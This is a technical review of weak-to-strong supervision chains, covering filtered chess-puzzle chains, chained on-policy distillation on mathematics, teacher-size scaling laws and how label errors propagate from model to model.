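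In the first version, with a constant PGR and evenly spaced ceilings, more links are always better. With a PGR of 0.5 per step, the end-to-end PGR is 0.5 with one step, 0.63 with two, 0.71 with three and 0.90 with ten. Enough links would bring the final student arbitrarily close to its ceiling, however poor the first teacher was. This is hard to believe, because neighbouring models become nearly identical as links are added, and each step starts to resemble the relabelling that failed for Zhou and colleagues.

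The second version gives a more plausible answer. Suppose PGR is 0.1 across the whole gap and rises linearly towards 0.6 as the gap shrinks to zero. The end-to-end PGR is then 0.1 for direct transfer, 0.35 with one intermediate model, 0.43 with two and 0.48 with three. It can never exceed 0.6. Most of the benefit comes from the first intermediate model, which works best when its ceiling score, not its size, is halfway between those of the two ends.

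Mirzadeh and colleagues found something similar in the reverse direction, using a large network to teach a small one through an intermediate "teacher assistant". Their teacher had 10 convolutional layers and the student had 2. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the student scored 72.57% when it learned directly from the teacher. It scored 72.75% with an 8-layer assistant, 73.15% with a 6-layer one and 73.51% with a 4-layer one. The 4-layer assistant, which gave the best result, was the closest to midway between teacher and student in accuracy, although the 6-layer one was midway in size.

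They also compared every route from 10 layers to 2 through the even-numbered sizes, this time on CIFAR-100. The route through all the sizes did best, though the other routes with several assistants came close. The paper states that an assistant of any size helps, but in its CIFAR-100 results the student scored 44.28% with an 8-layer assistant and 44.57% without one. Each score is the best test accuracy from 120 tuning trials, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence.

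When only a few assistants can be trained, Mirzadeh and colleagues give a way to search for the best route without trying every one. At each stage, the search keeps only the most accurate network of each size and extends the route from there. This works if a more accurate network of a given size is always the better teacher, which looks doubtful for supervision chains. The search also needs ground truth to identify the most accurate network.

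Another possible drawback of very small steps is that neighbouring sizes from one family may be too alike to teach each other much. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models' predictions agree beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Across 12 pairs of models, strong students gained more from weak supervision on tasks where they differed more from their teachers. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which could lower PGR towards the top of a chain. A formula that treats PGR as a function of the gap alone leaves out both effects.

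### What the extra steps cost

Suppose the four models have relative sizes of 1, 4, 16 and 64, every student trains on the same amount of data, and finetuning compute is proportional to size. Training the three students in the chain then takes 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 units of compute. Direct transfer trains only the largest student, which takes 64 units, so the chain uses 31% more. Training the first teacher takes the same amount of compute in both cases.

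If each model is $r$ times larger than the one before, training all the intermediate models takes less than $1/(r-1)$ of the compute needed to train the final student. This limit is one third when sizes increase by a factor of four, but it equals the final student's entire training compute when sizes double. For example, going from size 1 to size 64 by doubling takes 126 units of compute, almost twice the 64 needed for direct transfer.

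The intermediate models also have to label data. In the filtering method of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, running the teacher takes far more compute than training or applying the filter. Labelling takes less compute than finetuning, since processing a text once takes roughly a third of the compute of training on it once. In the example, labelling by the two intermediate models would add about 7 units if each student made one pass over its data. The steps must also run one after another, because each student needs its teacher's finished labels.

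The 20 extra units could instead go toward a larger final student, of size 84. In the example, ceilings rise by 15 points each time size quadruples, so this student's ceiling would be about 3 points higher. With a PGR of 0.5, direct transfer to the larger student would gain 1.5 points, while the chain would gain 9.4 under the first version of the recurrence. With a PGR of 0.1, the gains would be 0.3 and 3.9 points. These figures leave out the compute needed to pretrain the larger model, which would usually be much greater than the compute needed to finetune it. But the chain gains nothing from its 20 extra units if students recover none of their teachers' shortfall and PGR is the same for short and long steps.

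## Can filtering each teacher's labels make the gains accumulate?

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested this on chess puzzles, and the gains did accumulate, most clearly for the largest student. They built a chain of Qwen3 models and, at each link, kept only the labels that a small trained network rated most likely to be correct. The final student, with 14 billion parameters, solved 48.2% of the test puzzles. The same model solved 44.1% after filtered direct transfer and 39.1% after an unfiltered chain. This is one experiment on one task, and the filter needs its own supply of correct answers.

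### Scoring a label from the teacher's activations

The filter, which the team calls a trust function, relies on the teacher's internal activations. A model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, but earlier research had found that its activations often differ between the two cases. Training and applying the filter takes five steps:

1. The teacher answers puzzles for which the researchers have the correct moves, and they mark each answer right or wrong.
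2. They save the teacher's hidden state for each answer, meaning the numbers that its last layer produces at the answer's final token. Qwen3-0.6B, the first teacher, produces 1,024 of them.
3. They train a small four-layer network to predict from these numbers whether the answer was right. Its output is a score between 0 and 1.
4. The teacher labels a large pool of new puzzles, and the network scores every label.
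5. The student trains on the 50,000 labels with the highest scores.

The scorer's performance depends heavily on which hidden state it uses. In the team's preliminary tests, a scorer using the last layer ranked a random correct label above a random wrong one 96% of the time, compared with 77% for the first layer. The figure was 74% when the scorer used the last layer's state at the end of the puzzle, before the teacher had written anything, so much of the information about correctness appears only once the teacher has produced a move.

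In the main chess experiment, 95% of the labels that the filter kept matched the answer key, although the teacher solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles. If the teacher was equally weak on the pool, it would have had to label at least 690,000 puzzles to produce as many correct labels as the filter kept, even if the filter discarded no correct ones.

More than 6.9% of the pool's labels may have been correct. The scorer's mean squared error was 0.113, but if only 6.9% of labels were correct, a constant guess of 0.069 would have had an error of 0.064. Since the scorer was otherwise well calibrated, the teacher was almost certainly right more than 6.9% of the time on the examples the team used to evaluate the scorer, perhaps because they balanced that set. So it is hard to know how bad the unfiltered labels were.

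### The chain from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

The paper reports chain results for students of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, each teaching the next, but doesn't list every model size in the chain. The 4-billion-parameter student scored differently in the chain than under direct transfer, so another model probably came between it and the first teacher. That model was likely Qwen3-1.7B, the only one of intermediate size that the team used elsewhere.

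Each link also seems to have its own trust function. The team chose chess because the Lichess collection was large enough to train several trust functions and students in succession. The first trust function also couldn't be reused unchanged, because larger Qwen3 models have wider hidden states. But the appendices give the trust function's settings and accuracy only for the first teacher, so readers can't check whether the later ones were equally good.

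The table shows the percentage of test puzzles each student solved. The two "lead" rows are differences between the scores above them.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive chain | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Naive direct transfer from 0.6B | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Lead of the naive chain | 3.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Filtered chain | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Filtered direct transfer from 0.6B | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
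| Lead of the filtered chain | 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Filtered direct transfer from 8B | – | – | 46.1 |
| Ground truth, 50,000 puzzles | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

The filtered chain's lead over filtered direct transfer grows with each student, while the naive chain's lead over naive direct transfer is largest at the first student shown. For the 14-billion-parameter student, filtering alone adds 6.0 points to naive direct transfer, chaining alone adds 1.0, and the two together add 10.1, so chaining helps more when the labels are filtered.

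About half of the final 4.1-point lead comes from using a larger teacher. Filtered transfer from an 8-billion-parameter teacher outside the chain gives 46.1%, 2.0 points more than transfer from the smallest teacher. The larger teacher had presumably received only the brief finetuning on correct answers that the team gave its other stand-alone teachers. The remaining 2.1 points come from using the chain's own 8-billion-parameter model, which had learned from filtered weak labels. Encouragingly, training on weak labels did not make the model a worse teacher.

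The naive chain's small gain is roughly what the earlier recurrence predicts. Naive direct transfer already gave the 14-billion-parameter student a PGR of 0.94, so a better teacher could add only about 6% of its own improvement. The last teacher in the naive chain was 27.3 points better than the first, which gives a predicted lead of 1.6 points, compared with an actual lead of 1.0.

OpenAI's plain chess chain had more room to improve on direct transfer, which recovered almost nothing from its smallest teachers. The difference may come from what finetuning had to teach. Without finetuning, Qwen3 models scored 0.0% in this test, largely because they often failed to write a valid move. Even poor labels can teach a model to write moves in the right form, and a large student can then use whatever chess it learned in pretraining.

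### Is the widening lead larger than the noise?

Sampling error on the test set is small. The lowest nonzero score in the paper's appendices is 0.0069%, which would be one puzzle out of about 14,600. At that size, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of at most about 0.6 points.

Variation between training runs could be larger. The paper does not measure it for chess, but one of its ablations gives a rough idea. The 4-billion-parameter student scored 38.7% after training on 25,000 correct labels but 36.3% after training on 50,000. The 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 27.4% with 25,000 filtered labels and 25.4% with 50,000. More data of the same kind should not normally hurt, so differences of around 2 points may be noise. Noise of that size could explain the chain's leads at 4 and 8 billion parameters, though probably not its 4.1-point lead at 14 billion.

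The paper's significance tests compare filtered direct transfer with ground truth but don't include the chain. The team also tried three decoding settings for every model and reported the best score, which makes small differences slightly more uncertain.

Even if the widening is real, its cause is unclear. The 14-billion-parameter student is both the largest and the one at the end of the longest chain, so its size or the chain's length could explain its bigger lead. Keeping the final student at 14 billion parameters and varying only the number of intermediate models would separate the two effects.

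### Why filtered labels help

Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest that the filter does more than remove wrong labels. It also favours easier puzzles, and some of the "wrong" moves it keeps are actually good. They tested these ideas with direct transfer from Qwen3-0.6B, changing the choice of puzzles and the labels separately:

| Puzzles | Labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
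| Random | Teacher's | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Random, matched to the filter's difficulty | Teacher's | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Random | Correct | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by the filter | Correct | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |
| Chosen by the filter | Teacher's | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |

Easier puzzles are not the main reason. When the team gave students a random sample with the same spread of difficulty as the filtered set, the two smaller students improved by 2.7 points each and the two larger ones got slightly worse.

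Correcting the labels on random puzzles helps the 4-billion-parameter student most, adding 9.3 points. It adds only 1.8 points for the 14-billion-parameter student, which gains another 3.7 from switching to the filter's puzzles, still with correct labels. The team's conclusion that most of the benefit over ordinary ground-truth training comes from the choice of examples holds only for the 1.7- and 14-billion-parameter students. With correct labels, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter students did about a point worse when trained on the filter's puzzles than on random ones.

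The last row differs from the one above it in fewer than 5% of the labels, the ones where the teacher disagreed with the answer key. Restoring the teacher's moves raised the score by 0.1 to 1.8 points. These gains are small enough to be noise, but they appeared at every size. Stockfish, a strong chess engine, often rated such moves above the official answer when the team checked them, and about two-thirds of the retained moves led to a winning mate. A position can have two ways to force mate while the key lists only one, so a filter trained on the key can still keep good moves that the key rejects.

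The team also found that filtered examples push the student's internal representations in more similar directions during training, which they think makes learning more stable. A narrower set of puzzles would probably have the same effect, so the similarity may only reflect which examples were selected and not explain why filtering works.

None of these ablations covers the later links, where the explanation could differ. The labels kept by the first filter were already 95% correct, so a better teacher could make them only slightly more accurate, but it can solve puzzles that earlier teachers could not. If the chain's extra gain is real, it probably comes from a wider or harder selection of correctly labelled puzzles. Comparing the difficulty ratings of the puzzles selected at each link would test this, but the paper reports them only for the first teacher.

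### Beating ground truth without reaching a ceiling

The filtered chain's final student scored 8.2 points higher than the same model trained on ground truth. This does not mean that weak labels are better than correct ones, because the ground-truth score depends on the training set. The ground-truth run used 50,000 random puzzles to match the chain's budget, and each student saw them only once. In the ablations, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 43.6% instead of 39.9% when trained on the same number of correct labels for better-chosen puzzles.

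Filtering also did not match ground truth for the larger students in another model family, OLMo2. OLMo2-13B, an open model of similar size, reached 54.5% with 50,000 correct labels, well above the 48.2% at the end of the Qwen3 chain. With filtered direct transfer, it reached only 41.5%, even though its first teacher solved 28.5% of the puzzles, four times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. The team did not run an OLMo2 chain.

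PGR can exceed 1 because the baseline is not an upper limit. For the 14-billion-parameter student, it is 1.12 with filtered direct transfer and 1.25 with the filtered chain. The earlier recurrence does not hold here, because with a PGR above 1 it would imply that a better teacher produces a worse student, and the chain's result was the opposite.

The filtered chain reaches 121% on recovery, the team's own measure. Recovery is measured from the untrained model's score, which is zero on chess, so learning to write a valid move counts as recovered ability. A few worked examples in the prompt might have shown how much chess the untrained models already knew. Without that baseline, the 95% recovery for naive direct transfer is little evidence of how well the model learned chess from the weak labels.

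### The correct answers behind the filter

The trust scores for chess were probably learned from a large set of examples with known answers, although Uzunoğlu and colleagues' plain-language summary describes the scores as learned from a small one. The main scorer's accuracy matches that of a version trained on 50,000 labelled puzzles, and the first teacher needed another 10,000 before it could write valid moves. That would make about 60,000 correct answers for the first link alone, more than the 50,000 in the ground-truth baseline. Later links could reuse the same puzzles to train their scorers, because only the teacher's answers would change.

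The chain gets more out of these answers than ordinary finetuning did, because a scorer trained on 50,000 puzzles can then filter a far larger pool. But the chain still needs ground truth, and unlike in a plain chain, the researchers must be able to grade the work of every teacher, including the largest.

Fewer answers might be enough to train the scorer. A scorer trained on 1,000 puzzles ranked correct labels above wrong ones 84% of the time, and one trained on 100 did so 76% of the time. The team did not report training students with these weaker scorers, so the effect on the student is unknown, and small errors could matter more when each student becomes the next teacher.

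The teacher's confidence is the obvious filter that needs no correct answers. Keeping the moves the teacher gave the highest probability brought the 4-billion-parameter student to 36.9%, better than the trained filter and equal to the filtered chain. But the 14-billion-parameter student reached only 37.5%, slightly below its score with no filter. Nobody has tried confidence filtering in a chain.

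Another option is to train the scorer where answers are plentiful and apply it where they are scarce. This worked between multiple-choice tests, where a scorer trained on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, ranked labels correctly an average of 92% of the time on five other tests. It worked less well in mathematics, where a scorer trained on one set of problems let through about 31% wrong answers on a harder set. It failed almost completely between chess and multiple-choice questions, ranking labels correctly 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

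Some of this dependence may be unavoidable. Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data cannot always reveal whether learning from a weak supervisor will help. They construct two situations with the same inputs, supervisors and trained students, which can't be told apart without correct answers. In one, the student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 3 lower. When there are only a few supervisors to choose from, a limited number of correct answers can show whether learning from one will help. Their proofs concern linear students and the choice of supervisors, so they don't establish how many correct answers a filter for individual labels would need.

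### Would filtered chains work outside chess?

The mathematics experiments suggest a partial answer, although they tested only single steps. The team trained the same 8-billion-parameter student on filtered answers from different teachers and tested it on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. Replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher with a 4-billion-parameter one raised the student's score from 26.6% to 27.9%. But the larger teacher also solved more problems, so its training set was larger. Training on correct labels in the same two quantities produced the same 1.3-point rise, so the better teacher seems to have helped by supplying more usable problems. A chain in mathematics might keep gaining this way as long as the pool still contained unsolved problems.

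There seems to be no independent replication of the filtered chain, and most other work on selecting labels covers only one step. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) train the student to predict whether it can already answer a question correctly. Where the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the teacher's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

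With a 1.8-billion-parameter teacher and a 14-billion-parameter student, their method raised PGR from 0.45 to 0.71 on science questions and from 0.21 to 0.45 on a reading test, though the student stayed well short of its ceiling. The predictor learns from correct answers, which can come from a different dataset. When Lang and colleagues trained it on commonsense puzzles instead of science questions, accuracy on the science test fell only from 90.6% to 89.8%, still above the 88.1% from naive finetuning.

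This kind of filter might suit a chain because it could stop a strong student from unlearning what it already knows, which happened to GPT-4o-mini in the pirate experiment. But it could also make the chain more like self-training, which did not help when Zhou and colleagues had a model relabel its own data.

Lichess puzzles would allow a stricter test of whether filtering can work where nobody has the answers. Every puzzle has a difficulty rating, so researchers could train each scorer only on easy puzzles and use it to filter labels on hard ones. If the chain kept its lead, the filter would need correct answers only for problems people can already solve.

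## Why did chained on-policy distillation lose to direct transfer?

Bao and colleagues ran chains on mathematics problems using a training signal without labels, and every chain did slightly worse than direct transfer. The most likely reason is that the intermediate models scored well mainly because they were larger than the first teacher, and each new student was larger still. A student could gain from an intermediate model only what that model had learned from the first teacher, and the student could learn this directly from the first teacher.

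### Scoring the student's own work

On-policy distillation repeats four steps:

1. The student writes a solution to a problem.
2. The teacher processes the same text and computes the probability it would have given to each token the student chose.
3. Each token's reward is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

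In symbols, the reward for token $y_t$ is

$$r_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}$$

where $\pi_T(y_t)$ and $\pi_\theta(y_t)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give the token, based on the problem, $x$, and the solution so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the reward is about 0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is about −1.39. The reward does not depend on whether the final answer is right.

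A student fully optimized for this reward would match its teacher's probabilities exactly and lose any advantage over it. A weak teacher is therefore useful only for part of a run. Bao and colleagues ran 25 direct transfers between models of various sizes. In all of them, accuracy at first rose almost linearly with the student's distance from its starting point, measured as the square root of the KL divergence (which describes how far apart two sets of probabilities are). Later, accuracy rose more slowly, levelled off or fell. The falls were clearest with the smallest teacher, and the reward kept rising even when accuracy fell. The scores that follow are each student's peak, not its final score.

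*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that plain on-policy distillation can make a student worse. A 7-billion-parameter student that scored 56.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell to about 50% after distillation from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, which reinforcement learning had raised to 51.3%.

Their remedy is to reward only what the teacher gained from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. The new reward compares the teacher with its own earlier version:

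$$r_t^{\Delta} = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t)}{\pi_T^{\text{base}}(y_t)}$$

Suppose reinforcement learning raised the teacher's probability for a token from 0.3 to 0.4, and the student gives it 0.6. The plain reward is −0.41, because the student's probability is higher than the teacher's. The variant's reward is 0.29, because reinforcement learning made the token more likely. A separate penalty keeps the student close to its starting point. With this reward, the same student improved from 56.7% to 63.1%. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also rewards the difference between a better and a worse weak model, on the grounds that this difference depends much less on model size than the models themselves do.

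### Eight chains and their results

Bao and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all first finetuned to follow instructions. They used 14,800 problems for training and about 6,300 for testing, taken from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a harder set from competitions.

In the chains, only the 0.5-billion-parameter model went through reinforcement learning, which raised its score from about 16% to 39.8%. Eight chains started from this expert, five using the plain reward and three using the variant. Some went through every model size, while others skipped sizes. Unlike the chess chains, they used the same training problems at every step.

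The table compares the chains with direct transfer from the 0.5-billion-parameter expert. The starting scores are approximate and come from subtracting each plain direct run's gain from its peak.

| Student | Starting score | Plain, direct | Plain, chain | Variant, direct | Variant, chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B | 53.2 | 61.4 | 60.4 | 65.3 | 64.5 |
| 7B | 61.0 | 72.7 | 70.0–71.3 | 75.0 | 74.0 |
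| 14B | 72.6 | 77.7 | 76.8 | 79.9 | 79.4 |

Direct transfer beat chaining in every row, and longer plain chains scored slightly lower than shorter ones. Switching to the variant mattered more than chaining, adding 2 to 4 points to direct transfer. Reinforcement learning on the student itself still worked better than learning from any weak teacher, bringing the 3-billion-parameter model to 73.6%.

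The most surprising result, from the first two links of the chain, is that a higher-scoring model was a slightly worse teacher. After learning from the expert, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.0%, 13.2 points more than the expert. But the 3-billion-parameter student peaked at 60.4% when it learned from this model, compared with 61.4% when it learned directly from the expert.

### Is a one-point loss real?

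A model that solves 60% of 6,300 problems has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, and the difference between two such models has an error of up to about 0.9 points. Most of the gaps in the table are therefore close to the noise. Bao and colleagues also ran each configuration only once because of the compute required, so they could not measure variation between training runs.

Choosing each run's peak on the test set may have favoured direct transfer, because the team evaluated the direct runs more often than the chains, and more noisy measurements tend to produce a higher peak. If a run's true accuracy stayed flat and each evaluation had an independent error of 0.6 points, the best of 60 evaluations would beat the best of 20 by about 0.3 points on average.

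Every comparison favors direct transfer, but this agreement would be stronger evidence if the comparisons were independent. The longer chains appear to continue the shorter ones, and several chains share one direct run as their baseline, so a single lucky or unlucky run could affect several comparisons.

It is therefore uncertain whether chaining did any harm, but much clearer that it failed to produce the gain that the intermediate model's score would suggest. At 3 billion parameters, direct transfer had a PGR of 0.64, with reinforcement learning on the student as the ceiling. The earlier recurrence, in which a teacher's score determines how well it teaches, predicts that the chain would finish almost 5 points ahead of direct transfer. It finished 1 point behind, and noise can hardly explain a gap of nearly 6 points between prediction and result.

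### A law for teacher size and score

Bao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the student's peak from its size, its teacher's size and its teacher's score. For the plain method and a teacher no larger than its student, it is

$$1 - G_{\text{peak}} = 0.97\,N_S^{-0.30}\,N_T^{0.27}\,(1 - G_T)^{0.95}$$

Here $G_{\text{peak}}$ is the student's peak score, $G_T$ is the teacher's score, and $N_S$ and $N_T$ are the student's and teacher's sizes in billions of parameters. The left side is the share of problems the student still gets wrong. It falls when the student is larger or the teacher scores higher. It rises with the teacher's size, so the smaller of two teachers with equal scores should teach better.

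For the 3-billion-parameter student, the two teachers give

$$\text{0.5B expert: } 0.97 \times 3^{-0.30} \times 0.5^{0.27} \times 0.602^{0.95} \approx 0.357$$

$$\text{1.5B intermediate: } 0.97 \times 3^{-0.30} \times 1.5^{0.27} \times 0.470^{0.95} \approx 0.380$$

The formula predicts that the student will peak at about 64.3% with the expert as teacher and 62.0% with the intermediate model. Both predictions are too high, and the predicted gap of 2.3 points is larger than the actual 1.0, but the order is right. In the formula, the intermediate model's better score cuts the student's errors by 21%, but its size, three times the expert's, raises them by 35%. It would have needed a score of about 56% to teach as well as the expert, by the same formula.

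This agreement is weak evidence because the fit included the chains. Among teachers trained by reinforcement learning, size and score were almost perfectly correlated, so the fit could separate their effects only by including five students from the plain chains.

The team therefore ran another test that was not part of the fit. They taught the 7-billion-parameter student with a 3-billion-parameter model from early in its reinforcement learning, when it scored slightly higher than the fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter model. The last three columns give three formulas' predictions for the student's peak.

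| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's peak | Size only | Score only | Size and score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B, fully trained | 63.6 | 77.5 | 77.0 | 75.6 | 77.1 |
| 3B, early checkpoint | 66.0 | 73.8 | 79.5 | 76.3 | 74.1 |
| 3B, fully trained | 73.6 | 80.3 | 79.5 | 78.7 | 79.6 |

The early checkpoint was larger and more accurate than the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, but its student peaked 3.7 points lower. Only the formula that used both size and score predicted this order. The gap is several times the sampling error, so it is better evidence than the chain results that a higher-scoring teacher can produce a worse student. However, this is only one pair of runs, and the early checkpoint was an undertrained expert rather than a model distilled from another model.

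### What the intermediate model had to pass on

Size probably matters in the formula because it indicates how much of a teacher's score came from training. The 3-billion-parameter model already scored about 53% before any reinforcement learning, and by the early checkpoint it had eliminated about 27% of its errors. The fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter teacher had risen from about 39% to 63.6%, eliminating about 41% of its errors. In the chain, the 0.5-billion-parameter expert had eliminated about 28% of its errors and the intermediate model about 23%. In both comparisons, the teacher that had eliminated a larger share of its errors taught better, despite its lower score.

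The fitted exponents support this interpretation. Across the untrained models, errors fall with size roughly as $N^{-0.33}$. The factor $N_T^{0.27}$ in the law nearly cancels this effect for the teacher, leaving the approximate rule that a student eliminates about the same share of its errors as its teacher did. For the variant, the exponent on teacher size is 0.33 and the cancellation is almost exact. If the rule held exactly, an intermediate model would pass on the same proportional improvement it had received, and a chain would perform as well as direct transfer. Individual runs scatter widely around the rule, though. Students that learned directly from the 0.5-billion-parameter expert eliminated between 18% and 30% of their errors.

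For the variant, a tie also follows from the mathematics of an ideal run. Feng and colleagues show that a student trained until it can improve no further would satisfy

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_S(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_T^{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student before training, $y$ is a whole solution and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting point. Bao and colleagues' objective corresponds to $\alpha = 1$. In that case, the student's own change, $\log(\pi^*/\pi_S)$, equals the teacher's change apart from a constant for each problem. When this student becomes the next teacher, it supplies the same reward as the first teacher would have. Real training stops well short of this ideal, and imperfect copying at each link could then explain a small loss.

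The chains relied on a single run of reinforcement learning, at the bottom. Another run would add something new to pass on. Feng and colleagues trained one student on the changes from two separately trained teachers, one after the other, and report that the student combined the benefits of both.

Bao and colleagues connect their result to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), which found that a higher-scoring teacher helps only if it offers something the student has not already learned. In that paper, Li, Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with each of two teachers from its own model family. The student closed more than 80% of the gap with the first teacher, a copy of itself that had been through reinforcement learning. It did not improve with the second, a 7-billion-parameter model with a slightly higher score that had been trained by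 the same recipe as the student.

They then reversed the experiment, using the copy improved by reinforcement learning as the student. Learning from its own earlier version returned the student almost exactly to its old level. Learning from the 7-billion-parameter model did the same, even though that model outscored the student. The larger model's extra accuracy seems to have had no effect on the training signal.

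The intermediate models in the chains also scored no higher than the students they taught. The 1.5-billion-parameter teacher scored 53.0%, while its student scored about 53.2% before training. At the next link, the teacher scored 60.4% and the student started at about 61.0%. The last student started at 72.6%, above any chain-trained teacher of 7 billion parameters. The students still improved by several points, so they gained something useful from their teachers, but it wasn't the ability behind their higher scores.

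Teachers larger than their students can fail for other reasons. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with each of four teachers. The most capable teacher produced the worst student, which stayed near 2% on AIME 2025, while a smaller teacher, also trained by reinforcement learning, produced the best. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the teacher giving higher rewards to the student's wrong solutions than to its correct ones. This can't explain every failure, because the unsuccessful 7-billion-parameter teacher in Li and colleagues' experiment was as good as the successful one at ranking correct solutions above wrong ones.

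Bao and colleagues also suggest that each link in the chain narrows the set of features inherited from the expert. They take this idea from *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), which studied why small models fail to learn rare or complex tasks in pretraining. A small network can hold only a limited number of features and keeps those that reduce its overall error most, which usually belong to common and simple tasks. Among language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, only the larger ones learned the rare and complex tasks that the researchers had added to the training data.

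This explanation is a poor fit for a chain in which every student has more capacity than its teacher. The 0.5-billion-parameter expert has the least capacity, and direct transfer starts from it too. Features could still be lost if a student's own solutions rarely gave the teacher a chance to reward them, but the cause would then be the training signal rather than the student's size. Huang and colleagues did not study distillation, and Bao and colleagues offer the idea only as a possible explanation.

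### Why chess labels behave differently

Chains helped on chess, with and without filtering, because a better teacher could supply more correct moves or correct moves for harder puzzles. In on-policy distillation, the teacher supplies no answers, and its ability to solve the training problems seems to matter little.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, tested this with the kinds of teachers that Li and colleagues had compared. They gave each teacher one attempt at each problem, then collected 7,000 that both had solved and 7,000 that both had failed. With a teacher trained by reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter student gained 4.4 points after training on the solved problems and 6.1 after training on the failed ones. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher trained by the student's own recipe, it lost 0.6 points after training on the solved problems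 and gained nothing from the failed ones. A second pair of teachers from another model family produced the same pattern.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the student learns a way of reasoning, including where to keep several continuations open and where to commit to one. They measure this by the teacher's uncertainty at each token. When they gave an unsuccessful teacher the uncertainty pattern of a successful one, without changing which tokens it preferred, the student improved. A teacher's score on problems is at best an indirect measure of this pattern. Nobody has checked whether a chain of models preserves it.

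On-policy distillation also only scores what the student writes, while a label can contain an answer the student would never have produced. When Wang and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the original student nearly caught up with the distilled ones. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) compared 27 combinations of training route, model size and benchmark. In every one, the distilled student solved fewer problems in a single attempt than the original student had solved at least once in many attempts. Distillation made the student produce good solutions more often but did little to extend what it could solve, so a more capable intermediate teacher had few ways to help.

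Direct transfer also left the mathematics chains less room to improve. On chess, PGR fell as the gap between teacher and student widened. In the mathematics experiments, PGR for direct transfer from the smallest expert instead rose with student size, from about 0.55 at 1.5 billion parameters to roughly 0.8 at 7 and 14 billion. Much of this comes from the students' starting ability, since the largest would have had a PGR of about 0.69 with no training, but shorter steps still had no advantage that a chain could use.

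The same models behaved more like the chess students when they trained on solutions written by the teacher. With the 0.5-billion-parameter expert as teacher, the 14-billion-parameter student peaked at about 49%, which was 28.4 points lower than under on-policy distillation and far below where it had started. When teacher and student were the same size, the two methods differed by less than a point. Only long steps in model size were harmful, which is when a chain should help most, but all eight of Bao and colleagues' chains used on-policy distillation.

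## Do errors grow or shrink along a chain?

Errors can grow or shrink along a chain, depending largely on the kind of error. A student can average out its teacher's random errors, often within one link, but it can learn systematic errors and pass them to the next model. In one mathematical setting, error never rises from link to link, yet a chain can still perform worse than direct transfer. In another, error can keep doubling. Neither setting covers finetuning a whole language model, so the theory is more useful for identifying what correction depends on than for predicting a chain's score.

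### Two errors followed through three links

Suppose $M_1$ labels 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative and gets 100 of them wrong. If the mistakes have no pattern, about 45 of any 50 similar reviews still have the right label. $M_2$ can fit the 45 correct labels more easily than the five wrong ones, so it learns the right answer for the whole group. When $M_2$ labels new reviews for $M_3$, it avoids most of these errors, so they aren't passed on to $M_4$ either.

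Now suppose the 100 mistakes are all the sarcastic reviews, which $M_1$ labels positive because they are full of praise. The simplest rule that fits these labels is that sarcastic praise is positive. If $M_2$ learns this rule, it mislabels the sarcastic reviews in the next set. $M_3$ then learns the rule from $M_2$, and $M_4$ learns it from $M_3$, so the error rate is still 10% after three links.

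The larger models' pretraining offers the best chance of correcting the error. If $M_2$ understands sarcasm well enough to get 30 of the 100 right, $M_3$ gets less consistent evidence for the rule and may apply it less often. But the two versions of $M_1$ are equally accurate, so the earlier score recurrence would give the same result for both.

Random errors can also become systematic when examples are scarce. If a kind of review appears only three times in the training set, and each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 2.8% chance that at least two are wrong. In that case, a student that follows the majority would mislabel every review of that kind and pass this consistent error to the next student.

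A teacher that always gives its most probable answer is not random in the usual sense. It gets certain inputs wrong every time, as Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Its mistakes behave like noise only if the student finds no pattern that separates them from nearby correct labels.

### When must error fall?

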